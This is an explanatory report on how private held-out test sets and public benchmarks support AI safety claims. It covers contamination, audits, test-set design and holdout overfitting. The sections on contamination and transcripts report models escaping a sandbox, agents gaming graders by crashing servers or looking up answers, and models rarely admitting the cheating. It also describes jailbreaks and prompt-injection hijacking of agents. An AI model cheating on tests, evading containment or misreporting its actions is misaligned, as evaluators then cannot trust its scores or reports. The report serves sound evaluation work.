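# Private held-out evaluations and public benchmarks as evidence for AI safety claims

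## What private and public safety numbers are, and who relies on them

A safety evaluation is a test that gives an AI system a set of prompts or tasks and counts how often it responds unsafely. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before releasing a model. They publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the new model. Government institutes and independent firms also run their own tests. The results are usually numbers, which people use to support safety claims, meaning statements about a system's safety offered as grounds for a decision. For example, a developer might tell a regulator that its model falls below a danger threshold, or a software company might tell a bank that its assistant is safe for the bank's customers to use.

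A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. It is public if anyone can obtain and run the items and scoring rule. A private held-out set consists of items that the owner keeps away from the public and from the training and tuning of the model under test. Public benchmarks are valuable as evidence because outsiders can rerun them, but they are vulnerable to contamination, meaning that the model may have learned the answers during training. In that case, a good score proves little. Private items reduce that risk but require readers to trust whoever reports the result.

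### How a test produces a number

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example test of a customer-support agent, a model that can use software tools as well as talk. In this test item, a frustrated customer wants a refund. A second language model often plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer and uses the shop's software to check identity, pay the refund and send a confirmation. Graders then review the record. One piece of code checks that the refund went through, another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100, and a language model uses a written rubric to grade whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. The harness is the software that sets up the test, runs the items and adds up the scores.

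Anthropic presents this as a test of quality, but a safety test has the same parts. Suppose the customer is an impostor asking for a refund on someone else's account. Every refund the agent pays is then an unsafe response, and the failure rate is the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of items.

Each part can change that rate even when the model stays the same. Models answer differently from one run to the next, so testers often try each item several times and must decide how to count the results. If an assistant answers a given prompt unsafely 1% of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in three tries is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, so testers could report either figure for the same behavior. A grader that misses a fifth of the unsafe answers will also lower the rate, by reporting eight failures instead of ten. For that reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language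 Models* (2026) recommends comparing a model grader's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide for outside testers.

Safety numbers also depend on whether a company tested the model alone or the finished product, so buyers can't directly compare one company's results for a bare model with another's for a finished product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on challenging prompts for the model alone, without the product's filters and other safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 both alone and on claude.ai, and found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved its handling of harmful requests.

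An assistant can get a failure rate of zero by refusing every request. Both companies therefore also check for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests.

The choice of test items probably affects a safety number more than anything else. OpenAI built its main safety set, the Production Benchmarks, around conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A 5% failure rate on such a set would not mean that one conversation in twenty goes wrong. In AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark and its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. People who make safety claims nearly always want the broader quantity, but if the benchmark is made up of hard cases, a wider sample of similar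 questions still gives a rate for hard cases.

### Content and design

Most tests are neither fully private nor fully public. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) divides a benchmark into content and design. Content covers the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the method for combining the individual scores into one figure. Design covers the construct, which is the property the test is meant to measure (willingness to help with fraud, for example), and the evidence that the scores track that property. An owner can publish either one and withhold the other.

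HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project, releases its prompts and the models' outputs and documents its 42 scenarios and seven metrics. The data company Scale AI keeps the items in its SEAL leaderboards secret, along with much of their design. On Chatbot Arena, users type in their own prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. No developer can know these prompts in advance, but the scoring formula is fixed and public, and the design is fairly open. NIST tests face recognition on secret images but publishes its protocols and detailed results.

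Truong and colleagues use the old name for the NIST tests, the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST now splits them into one program for recognizing people and another for analyzing images (*Face Technology Evaluations*). In *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, Grother (2025) lists both "sequestered datasets" and "transparent" as features of these benchmarks. The two are compatible because a benchmark can keep its content private and still disclose its design.

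The positions are rough, though. Truong and colleagues place SEAL in the fully private corner of their chart, yet they rate the openness of its design as low to moderate and credit Scale with sharing its methodology. Chatbot Arena later releases prompts and votes. Anyone who needs to know what a particular test conceals has to ask about each component.

The paper recommends keeping a test's content private and making its design public, as is done with the SAT, the American university admissions exam. Its owner, the College Board, keeps the live questions secret but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The argument rests on case studies and economic models of incentives, but some of the models the paper reviews count against it, because they show that hiding a fixed rule can make the results less accurate. The paper also doesn't measure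 whether readers trust such a hybrid more. Still, the split helps people who have to judge a safety claim know what to ask for when they can't see the test items. If a vendor reports a good result on a private "fraud" test, the design documents should show whether the items were requests to write scam emails or attempts to trick the assistant into paying the wrong person.

Truong and colleagues point out a limit to the SAT comparison. A student remembers a few questions after the exam, but a tester who runs private items on a commercial model usually sends every item to the servers of the company being tested. That company may log the items, so it can know them even if they are kept from the public.

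### Who holds the private set

Sometimes the developer controls the private test. OpenAI selects the conversations in its Production Benchmarks, writes the policies that define an unsafe response, and runs the test. It cautions that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should not generally compare scores from different system cards. Keeping a test set private also does not guarantee that it is held out from training. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, OpenAI generated half the items with an attacker model that had supplied no training data. This precaution was necessary because a company can train on its own secret test, or on something close to it, more easily than anyone else can. Still, developers sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful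 requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models did.

In other cases a third party owns the test set, so the developer does not choose the questions. Scale AI picks the items for SEAL and ranks other companies' models on them, and the ARC Prize Foundation does much the same with ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The foundation calls one part of that test "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks. The owner may also have interests of its own. Scale, for example, supplies training data to the industry it grades.

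Governments can also keep private test sets, and NIST calls its own "sequestered". In July 2026 NIST (2026) set out the plan for a new testing program in which developers volunteer their models and the agency scores them on unseen data. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video, so the program has no safety numbers yet. The program's question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, states that a score is not an approval or endorsement of the product.

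The choice among these sets can change how a model is rated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks, the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and PortBench, its own unpublished programming test (CAISI, 2026). On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. DeepSeek trailed Opus by 44% to 60% on PortBench and by 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's model was level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but with one about eight months old on CAISI's suite, which was fixed before the results came in.

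These scores measure ability, not safety, and keeping tests private does not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek also trailed Opus 4.6 on a cybersecurity test that CAISI assembled from an existing challenge platform and does not count as held-out. Different tests require different skills, and a developer that picks its own tests can choose ones that suit its model.

### From a count to a claim

"The assistant gave 6 unsafe responses in 2,000" is a descriptive statement, because it reports a test result that someone with the records could confirm. "The assistant is safe for release" is normative, because it asserts that the result is good enough for a purpose. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a rule for telling the two apart in research papers. A claim is normative if the abstract, conclusion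 or policy discussion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. They wrote the rule for the most capable general-purpose models, but it works equally well for a modest customer-service product.

Getting from the description to the verdict requires premises that the test does not supply. Six in 2,000 is 0.3%. At 10,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean 30 unsafe responses daily if real conversations resemble the test items. But real conversations may be much tamer, or may include tricks the testers didn't think of. The failure rate also doesn't measure severity, so six rude replies count the same as six leaks of a stranger's address. Someone has to decide which failures matter and how many are tolerable, and that decision is often implicit in the wording. For example, a vendor that writes "our assistant passes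 the benchmark" has already chosen a pass mark.

### What regulators and customers decide

A regulator uses safety numbers to decide whether a developer has met its legal duties and, in some systems, whether a model may stay on the market. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. How much officials can check depends on their powers and on the access that companies grant, which can go well beyond a buyer's. CAISI, a testing body and not a regulator, ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled when it compared them with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Official testers can also produce numbers that the developer never published. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI measured how often hidden instructions in emails,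 calendar events and documents could hijack an agent into doing an attacker's work, and Z.ai had reported no such results. The attacks came from a public collection of 31, so a government test does not have to use secret material.

A customer has a narrower decision to make about whether to buy this product, for which job, and with how much human supervision. That decision depends on the customer's business. In an example from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an employer that screens job applicants may worry most about missing strong candidates or about letting weak ones through, and each worry calls for a different measure. The customer can rerun a public benchmark. It can also test its own conversations on the product as sold, with every filter in place, which is closer to what its users will encounter. It normally cannot read the vendor's private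 test items, and it cannot tell whether the vendor's engineers tuned the model on them. It can ask for the design documents or pay a third-party evaluator to investigate.

Governments also buy AI systems. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing. NIST says the agreement is meant to support AI evaluation during procurement.

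### The example vendor

A hypothetical company sells businesses a customer-service assistant that answers questions from the public. Before its sales team approaches a large new client, the company runs two safety tests. The assistant gives no unsafe responses on a public benchmark of 1,000 items and 6 (0.3%) on a private held-out set of 2,000 items.

The company has to decide which number to give the client. The sales team wants to quote the zero, which is accurate and which the client could confirm by rerunning the benchmark. An engineer objects that the benchmark items have been on the internet for anyone to train on, and that the company now knows about six failures on the private set. A colleague replies that the client cannot see the private items, so it can't tell whether 6 in 2,000 reflects a demanding test or an easy one. Quoting both numbers would be more candid, but the client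 would then want to know why they differ, and the company is not sure. The two sets may cover different kinds of request, or one of them may have been in the assistant's training data. The true failure rates may also be closer together than the measured rates of 0 and 0.3%.

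## Checking whether a public benchmark score is inflated

The engineer at the example vendor worries that the assistant's zero failure rate on the public benchmark reflects contamination, not safety. Contamination means that a model has picked up information about the answers, either in training or during the test. It makes a model look safer than it is on a test of safe behavior, but more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Most research on contamination uses mathematics, coding and medical questions, so its findings may not all apply to safety tests.

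### Five routes

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes of contamination by whether the information arrived during training or during the test and, if during training, what it was about.

Direct contamination occurs when test items, including translated or reworded copies, end up in the training data. The engineer suspects this explains the vendor's zero. The remedy is to keep the items off the internet or, if they are already public, to remove copies from the training data.

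Derivative contamination occurs when a model has trained on the material used to write a test's items, even though the items themselves never leaked. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test whose designers wrote the questions from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the answers without reasoning. A private set of jailbreaks would have the same weakness if its owner adapted them from a public forum. Designers can reduce the risk by tracking where each item came from and by writing items whose answers aren't stated in any single source.

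Temporal contamination affects questions that ask a model to predict something already known. For example, a test might ask which gene causes a disease, using only evidence from before the discovery. If the model's training data run past the discovery, it can recall the answer instead of predicting it. Test designers avoid this by asking about things nobody knew when training ended.

Sometimes the items are new but their pattern is familiar to the model, which Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination. They point to models that do well on newly written word problems but often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They recommend choosing a set of such harmless changes before scoring, then reporting the score on both the original and the altered items.

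Finally, a model can get the answer during the test, which is mainly a concern with agents. The answer may be in a file left in the test environment, on a public website, or on a system that the agent has to break into. Testers can clean up the environment, cut off the network and read the record of the agent's actions. But isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when models escaped their sandbox during an evaluation.

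### Does a private set close only one route?

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private held-out set closes only the direct route. For the training routes, this is partly true by definition. They class an exposure as direct if holding the benchmark out would have prevented it, so privacy alone can't close the derivative, temporal or distributional routes. This leaves open the more important question of whether those routes inflate scores on private sets in practice.

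There is good evidence that training on a public benchmark can inflate scores on a private set drawn from the same pool, even if the private set never leaks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, split public benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3, a model with openly published training data, on copies of one half. They then tested it on both halves. The unseen half is equivalent to such a private set, since the model never trained on it. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it rose by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, but this evidence is weaker, since Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on the one paired with MuSR.

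The claim goes too far for answers acquired during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, recommend private test sets as one defense for agents that search the web. An agent can't find an answer key that nobody has posted. Angulo and colleagues come close to conceding this when they note that a held-out set is compromised once an agent can reach it online. It would be fairer to say that a private set closes the direct route and, while it stays offline, the web-search part of the acquired route, but does nothing about a solution left on the test machine.

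Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested their scheme on a broad set of known contamination cases, so it may handle some routes or overlaps badly. It still gives someone judging a score a useful list of questions, especially since none of the 38 documents they audited addressed all five routes.

### Searching for overlap

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. OpenAI searched for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Only someone with the training data can do this, and for most commercial models only the developer has it. The example vendor can't run this check if it built its assistant on another company's model.

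These searches miss many reworded test items. Spiesberger and colleagues checked all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its first-stage bulk text for what they call semantic duplicates, which pose the same task as a test item in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. All the filters together removed about 11% for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP.

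They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in one of the training datasets, even though the Olmo team had run its own decontamination. (The team has since fixed the error.)

Models seem to learn enough from reworded copies of test items to raise their scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items were semantic duplicates. When they trained models on a mix with that share of duplicates, accuracy on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. So if a developer reports that it searched for overlap and found none, the searched data probably contain no word-for-word copies, but they could still contain many reworded ones. The search also can't detect answers that an agent looks up during the test.

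### Rewriting the items

Someone without access to the training data can reword each public item and test the model on both versions. If the model does better on the published wording, it may have been trained on that wording. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) builds an audit on this idea and measures how much contamination the audit misses.

They sampled 200 questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a public set of science questions. For each question they produced two rewrites that kept the facts and the answer. The gap for a question is

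gap = score on the public wording − average score on the two rewrites,

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. A model that gets the public wording and only one of the rewrites right has a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The audit averages these gaps over the 200 questions.

A rewrite can be slightly harder or clumsier than the original, so a positive average gap does not prove contamination. Opoku and Banahene wrote 100 control questions that had never been public, 60 in arithmetic and 40 in science, and rewrote them the same way. No model can have memorized these questions, so any gap on them comes from the rewriting. They subtract the control gap from the benchmark gap to get the advantage due to exposure. They also allow for a mismatch of 2 points in either direction, because rewriting may not affect the control questions exactly as it affects the benchmark's.

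For example, Phi-3-mini, a small open model, had a gap of 1.8 points on GSM8K, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Its control gap was 0.8 points, with a margin of 4.9. The advantage from exposure could therefore be as low as (1.8 − 3.5) − (0.8 + 4.9) − 2, or about −9 points, and as high as (1.8 + 3.5) − (0.8 − 4.9) + 2, or about +11. The range in the published analysis is even wider because it corrects for combining two uncertain estimates. These data are consistent with no advantage and also with an advantage of ten points.

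Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on GSM8K and ARC. The ten average gaps ran from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met their rule for claiming an advantage from exposure. However, in simulations with a true ten-point advantage, the rule detected it in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The raw gap, without the control questions, would have revealed an advantage of that size at least 95% of the time, but either exposure or awkward rewriting could cause such a gap.

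The more important experiment used four small models deliberately trained on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions, with another 100 kept out of training for comparison. Further training changes a model's accuracy on everything, so the gains on the leaked questions were measured relative to the comparison questions. On average, accuracy rose by 25.2 points on the leaked wording and by 19.2 points on rewrites the models had never seen. A rewriting audit detects only the 6-point difference, so it misses an estimated 76% of the effect (19.2/25.2). The uncertainty runs from 50% to 113%, where a figure above 100% would mean that the models gained more on the rewrites than on the wording they had trained on. This happened with one of the four models, so an audit would have found nothing wrong even though its accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 18 points relative to the comparison questions.

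The audit did even worse on ARC, a multiple-choice test, because its rewrites changed the question but not the answer options. In the one successfully contaminated model, a leak raised accuracy by 49 points, but the audit showed a gap of −2. About 20 points of the gain remained when the options were reworded too.

These were small models, and the leak was deliberate and concentrated, so the 76% may not hold for a large commercial model that was accidentally trained on a benchmark. The direction of the result is plausible, though, because a model that has learned the answer to a question should often be able to give it when the question is reworded. If the failure rate stayed at zero after the vendor's public prompts were rewritten, the engineer could conclude that the assistant's refusals don't depend on the exact published wording, but the assistant could still have been trained on every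 one of those prompts.

### Writing new items to match

A stronger check uses new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the benchmark's. The best-known example is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI built to test scores on GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,205 problems, which people wrote without help from any language model.

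Most of the work went into showing that the new problems were no harder than those in GSM8K. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two older models, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

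Accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The models tested are long out of date, so their scores aren't evidence about current ones, but the checks on difficulty are still a good standard for attributing a drop to contamination.

A model that does equally well on old and new items probably isn't relying on memorized answers, but it may still have trained heavily on the pattern the old items follow. The more closely the new items imitate the old ones, the more they share that pattern. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on one half of a benchmark can also raise scores on the other half.

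The closest safety equivalent found much larger drops, but its new prompts were matched much less closely to the public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, which screen the prompts sent to a chatbot and block harmful ones, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but scored only 56.2% on the public prompts.

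The mix of prompts explains part of these drops. By Young's counts, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through will score better on the public prompts without being any better at catching attacks. LlamaGuard-3-8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it passed 97.3% of harmless prompts overall. If that rate held in both sets, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so most of its drop came from the mix. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives a fall from about 91% to about 30%, which the mix doesn't explain.

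Contamination may not have caused that drop. The public prompts tend to be open requests for something harmful, such as malware. The new ones include a plausible professional reason that disguises the purpose, such as a claim to work for a supplier who needs to get into the vendor database. One is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which an honest person might well ask. Young acknowledges that the gap could reflect the different style of the prompts instead of memorization. The result therefore does not justify accusing the developer of training on the test, but it is still worrying for a company choosing a guard, because a high public score did not carry over to a different kind of attack.

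### Splitting by date

If a benchmark contains items from different years, a tester can compare the model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop on the newer items suggests that the model had seen the older ones.

*GuardNet* (2026), a paper on detectors for malicious prompts, reports that a detector called protectai-v2 got a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. (F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) On 200 prompts published after the detector's release, it scored 0.000. *GuardNet* treats this drop as evidence of memorization. But the newer prompts are plainly worded harmful requests mixed with harmless ones, and a detector built to spot hidden instructions might ignore such requests regardless of when they were published. Because the date and type of prompt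 changed together, the test can't show which change caused the drop.

Date splits have other weaknesses. Developers report their own training cutoffs, and outsiders usually can't verify them. Later rounds of training blur the date further. Angulo and colleagues also cite research in which reformatting the questions was enough to create or remove the drop in scores after the cutoff, and they treat date splits as evidence, not proof. If a model does equally well on items from before and after the cutoff, its score probably doesn't depend on having seen the older ones. But new items can follow an old template, and an agent with web access can look up a question posted the same day.

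### Reading the transcripts

For agents, testers can read the transcript, which records the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down, to check whether the model found the answer during the test. They don't need access to the training data to do this.

CAISI used language models to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string of text, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with an answer or walkthrough from the web, and one such case for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, o3 looked up a later version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks and copied the idea behind the fix. Hamin and Edelman, who summarized the findings for the agency, report that these cases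 make up 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of the SWE-bench ones. They call the figures lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

A more common problem was grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring program without learning the answer. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench asks agents to attack a server through a particular software flaw. In 4.8% of transcripts, the agent got credit by simply crashing the server. Keeping some of those tasks private did not prevent this because the weakness was in the scoring.

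These counts date from 2025. For newer models, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts, while CAISI counted successes, so they do not show that cheating has become more common. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them.

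The problem can be much larger when the task involves searching the web. Wang and colleagues studied research agents on six public medical benchmarks. On the worst affected, MedMCQA, agents could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

A clean review doesn't rule out cheating, because reviewers can fail to recognize it. On one benchmark, the automated detector that Wang and colleagues used caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified. Asking the model isn't a reliable substitute for review either. When AISI asked models about their own attempts, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox might also alter the transcript, so Angulo and colleagues want testers to monitor the sandbox boundary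 from outside as well. Transcripts also don't show what a model learned in training.

Preventing cheating is often easier than detecting it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the agency now runs its coding tests entirely offline and limits its cybersecurity tests to approved websites and software downloads. It also recommends deleting files that give away solutions and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. However, real users' agents will have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model can do.

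### Why tuning to a known safety set can mislead

Developers have good reason to train on known harmful prompts. People will try jailbreaks that are circulating online, and a model that refuses them is safer against those people. Prior exposure to the prompts counts as contamination only when someone uses the score to support a broader claim than a score on familiar prompts can justify.

Training rewards the model for refusing the benchmark's prompts but doesn't determine which feature of those prompts it responds to. If most of them contain words like "malware" or "bomb", the model can bring its failure rate close to zero by refusing whenever those words appear, without learning to recognize harmful intent. It will then also refuse new prompts in the same style, so fresh items written to match the benchmark may not expose the problem. But it may still comply with a request for the same harmful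 help worded as a security audit.

Suppose the example vendor's assistant gave unsafe responses to 5% of harmful requests of every kind, and the vendor then tuned it on the public benchmark until its failure rate there reached zero. If 10% of real users' harmful requests resemble the benchmark and the tuning has no effect on the rest, the failure rate across all their harmful requests falls only from 5% to 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%, so the benchmark score greatly overstates the improvement.

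How often this happens with safety training is uncertain. Spiesberger and colleagues found the pattern on reasoning and coding tests, where gains spread within a benchmark but mostly not beyond it. Qwen3Guard's results in Young's test fit the same explanation but don't prove it. Some safety training surely generalizes, and a developer can find out how much by testing requests that differ from the training prompts in style as well as wording. The vendor's engineer could start by asking whether anyone used the 1,000 public prompts, or close copies of them, to tune the assistant. If someone did, the zero shows that the assistant now handles those prompts, but it is weak evidence about how the assistant handles anything else a customer's users might type.

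## Building a private test set and keeping it held out

The example vendor can avoid the doubts about its public score by writing its own test items and keeping them away from everyone who trains the assistant. Writing the items mostly takes care and money. Keeping them held out is harder, because every use of the set reveals something about the items, either to the company that runs the model or to the team that reads the results.

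### Writing the items

The vendor first has to decide what it is measuring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the construct precisely, state what the definition leaves out and measure its components separately. This advice is for people who run existing tests, but it applies at least as much to people who build new ones. If the vendor asked its staff for items about "safety", each writer would have to guess what that meant. "The assistant must not reveal one customer's personal data to another person, whatever reason that person gives" is narrow enough for two people to agree on which items belong and which answers fail. If the vendor also worries about fraudulent refunds, it should write those items as a separate group and report their rate separately, because a good result on one group could hide a bad result on the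 other.

The items also have to be new in substance, not reworded copies of public jailbreaks. Better sources are the vendor's customer conversations, with personal details replaced, and attacks its staff invent after reading the product's rules. The vendor should record where each item came from and search public benchmarks for close matches. As Truong and colleagues describe, some benchmark owners generate items from templates during the test, so no model can have seen the exact wording, though it may have learned the template.

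### Splitting the set and sealing one part

Developers need some private items to work with, so the vendor should split the set before anyone runs it. The International Network suggests three groups with no items in common: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings of the test, and 20–30% for the final result. Nobody should look at the final group during tuning.

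The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for safety tests because failures are rare. If the vendor sealed a quarter of 2,000 items, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.3% would fail only 1.5 of the 500 sealed items on average and would have a 22% chance of failing none (0.997⁵⁰⁰). The vendor would do better to seal most of its items and tune on a few hundred.

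A random split isn't enough either. If a staff member wrote ten versions of the same trick and five ended up in each part, tuning on the visible five would teach the assistant to handle the sealed five. Similarly, training on one half of a public benchmark raised scores on the other half. The vendor should therefore keep all versions of a trick in the same part.

Someone who doesn't train the assistant should hold the sealed items and run the test, and the training team should receive a total score, not the transcripts. The network recommends keeping full logs of each run, including the prompts, answers, grader's decisions, model version, code version and settings, and tagging each run as debugging, development or final. These logs contain the whole test, so they need the same protection as the items. The vendor can also use them to tell a client how many times it has used the set. The network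 also considers preregistration good practice, which means settling the test plan before collecting any data. The vendor would write down which version it will test, how many times and what result counts as a pass.

### What the model's owner sees

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that anyone who tests a commercial model through its API (the connection to the owner's servers) hands the owner the whole test in plain text. Testers could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but owners rarely share the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the weights are expensive, secret and potentially dangerous. The evaluators who do get them mostly have close ties to the owner. Exposing the test also hurts the owner, because readers of a good score can't rule out that the test leaked.

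This exposure probably matters more for safety tests than for tests of ability. A company that logs a mathematics question still has to find the answer before training on it. If it logs a harmful request, it already has nearly everything it needs, because the right response is usually a refusal.

If the vendor built its assistant on another company's model, a single run of the private set sends that company all 2,000 items. The vendor can ask for contract terms that forbid the company from storing, reading or training on the prompts. These should prevent routine reuse, which is probably the most likely way for the items to reach the training data, and they give the vendor a legal claim if the company breaks them. But the vendor can't inspect the company's servers, so it would probably never learn of a breach. The vendor should also check the terms for exceptions. The company may promise not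 to train on prompts but still store them, or promise not to store them except when its abuse filter flags them, which could happen with much of a safety test.

Scale AI blocks models from its SEAL leaderboards if they may have seen its prompts through an API. The vendor can't do that with its own assistant, but it can treat every item it sends as exposed and keep a reserve that it never sends. If a later version does much better on the exposed items than on the reserve, someone may have trained it on the exposed items. Cryptographic protocols and secure hardware are a technical alternative to trusting the owner.

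### When results steer training

A developer that never leaks an item can still wear out its own test set. Suppose a company trains 100 candidate models, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 private items. Each model fails 10 items on average, but some get lucky. The chance that a given model fails three or fewer is

P(X ≤ 3) = Σ C(1000, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ for i = 0 to 3, or about 1%.

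If a company tests 100 models on the same 1,000 items, and each model independently fails 1% of the time, any one model has about a 1% chance of failing three or fewer items. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The best model fails 3.1 items on average, so a company that picks it will typically report a failure rate of about 0.3%, even though nobody has cheated or trained on the items. On 1,000 fresh items, the same model would fail about 10.

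The size of the error depends on the number of candidates and items. With ten candidates, the best would typically fail 5 or 6 items. With 100 candidates and 10,000 items, it would fail about 75, or 0.75%. The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. Candidates from the same training run probably fail many of the same items, which makes the error smaller. If the candidates differ in safety, the one with the best score will tend to be safer, but its score will still exaggerate how safe it is.

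The example vendor's private result, 6 failures in 2,000, is also 0.3%. A client should therefore ask how many versions of the assistant the vendor tested on those items before choosing this one.

Fixing the failures damages the test set more than using it to choose among finished models. If an engineer reads the six failed conversations and trains the assistant to handle them, those items can no longer measure how it handles requests it hasn't seen. The other 1,994 items lose some value too, because the team now knows which kinds of request need no work. The vendor should still fix the failures, since finding them is one of the main reasons to test, but it then needs different sealed items for the result it reports to clients.

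### How quickly a holdout wears out

If a company settles on all its models before it sees any scores, the damage grows slowly. For k models and n items, a standard bound is

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 100 models and 1,000 items, all scores are within 6.4 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. With 10,000 models, the margin widens only to 8.0 points.

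This bound no longer applies once developers use earlier scores to design later models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large the error can then get, using an attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Competitors submit yes-or-no answers to n hidden items and see their score. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that beat 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than not, so the vote beats chance by an amount that grows like √(k/n). On any other items, the vote is still no better than chance. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the gap between its score and its true accuracy about ten times as large, as long as there are enough hidden items that the score doesn't reach its ceiling.

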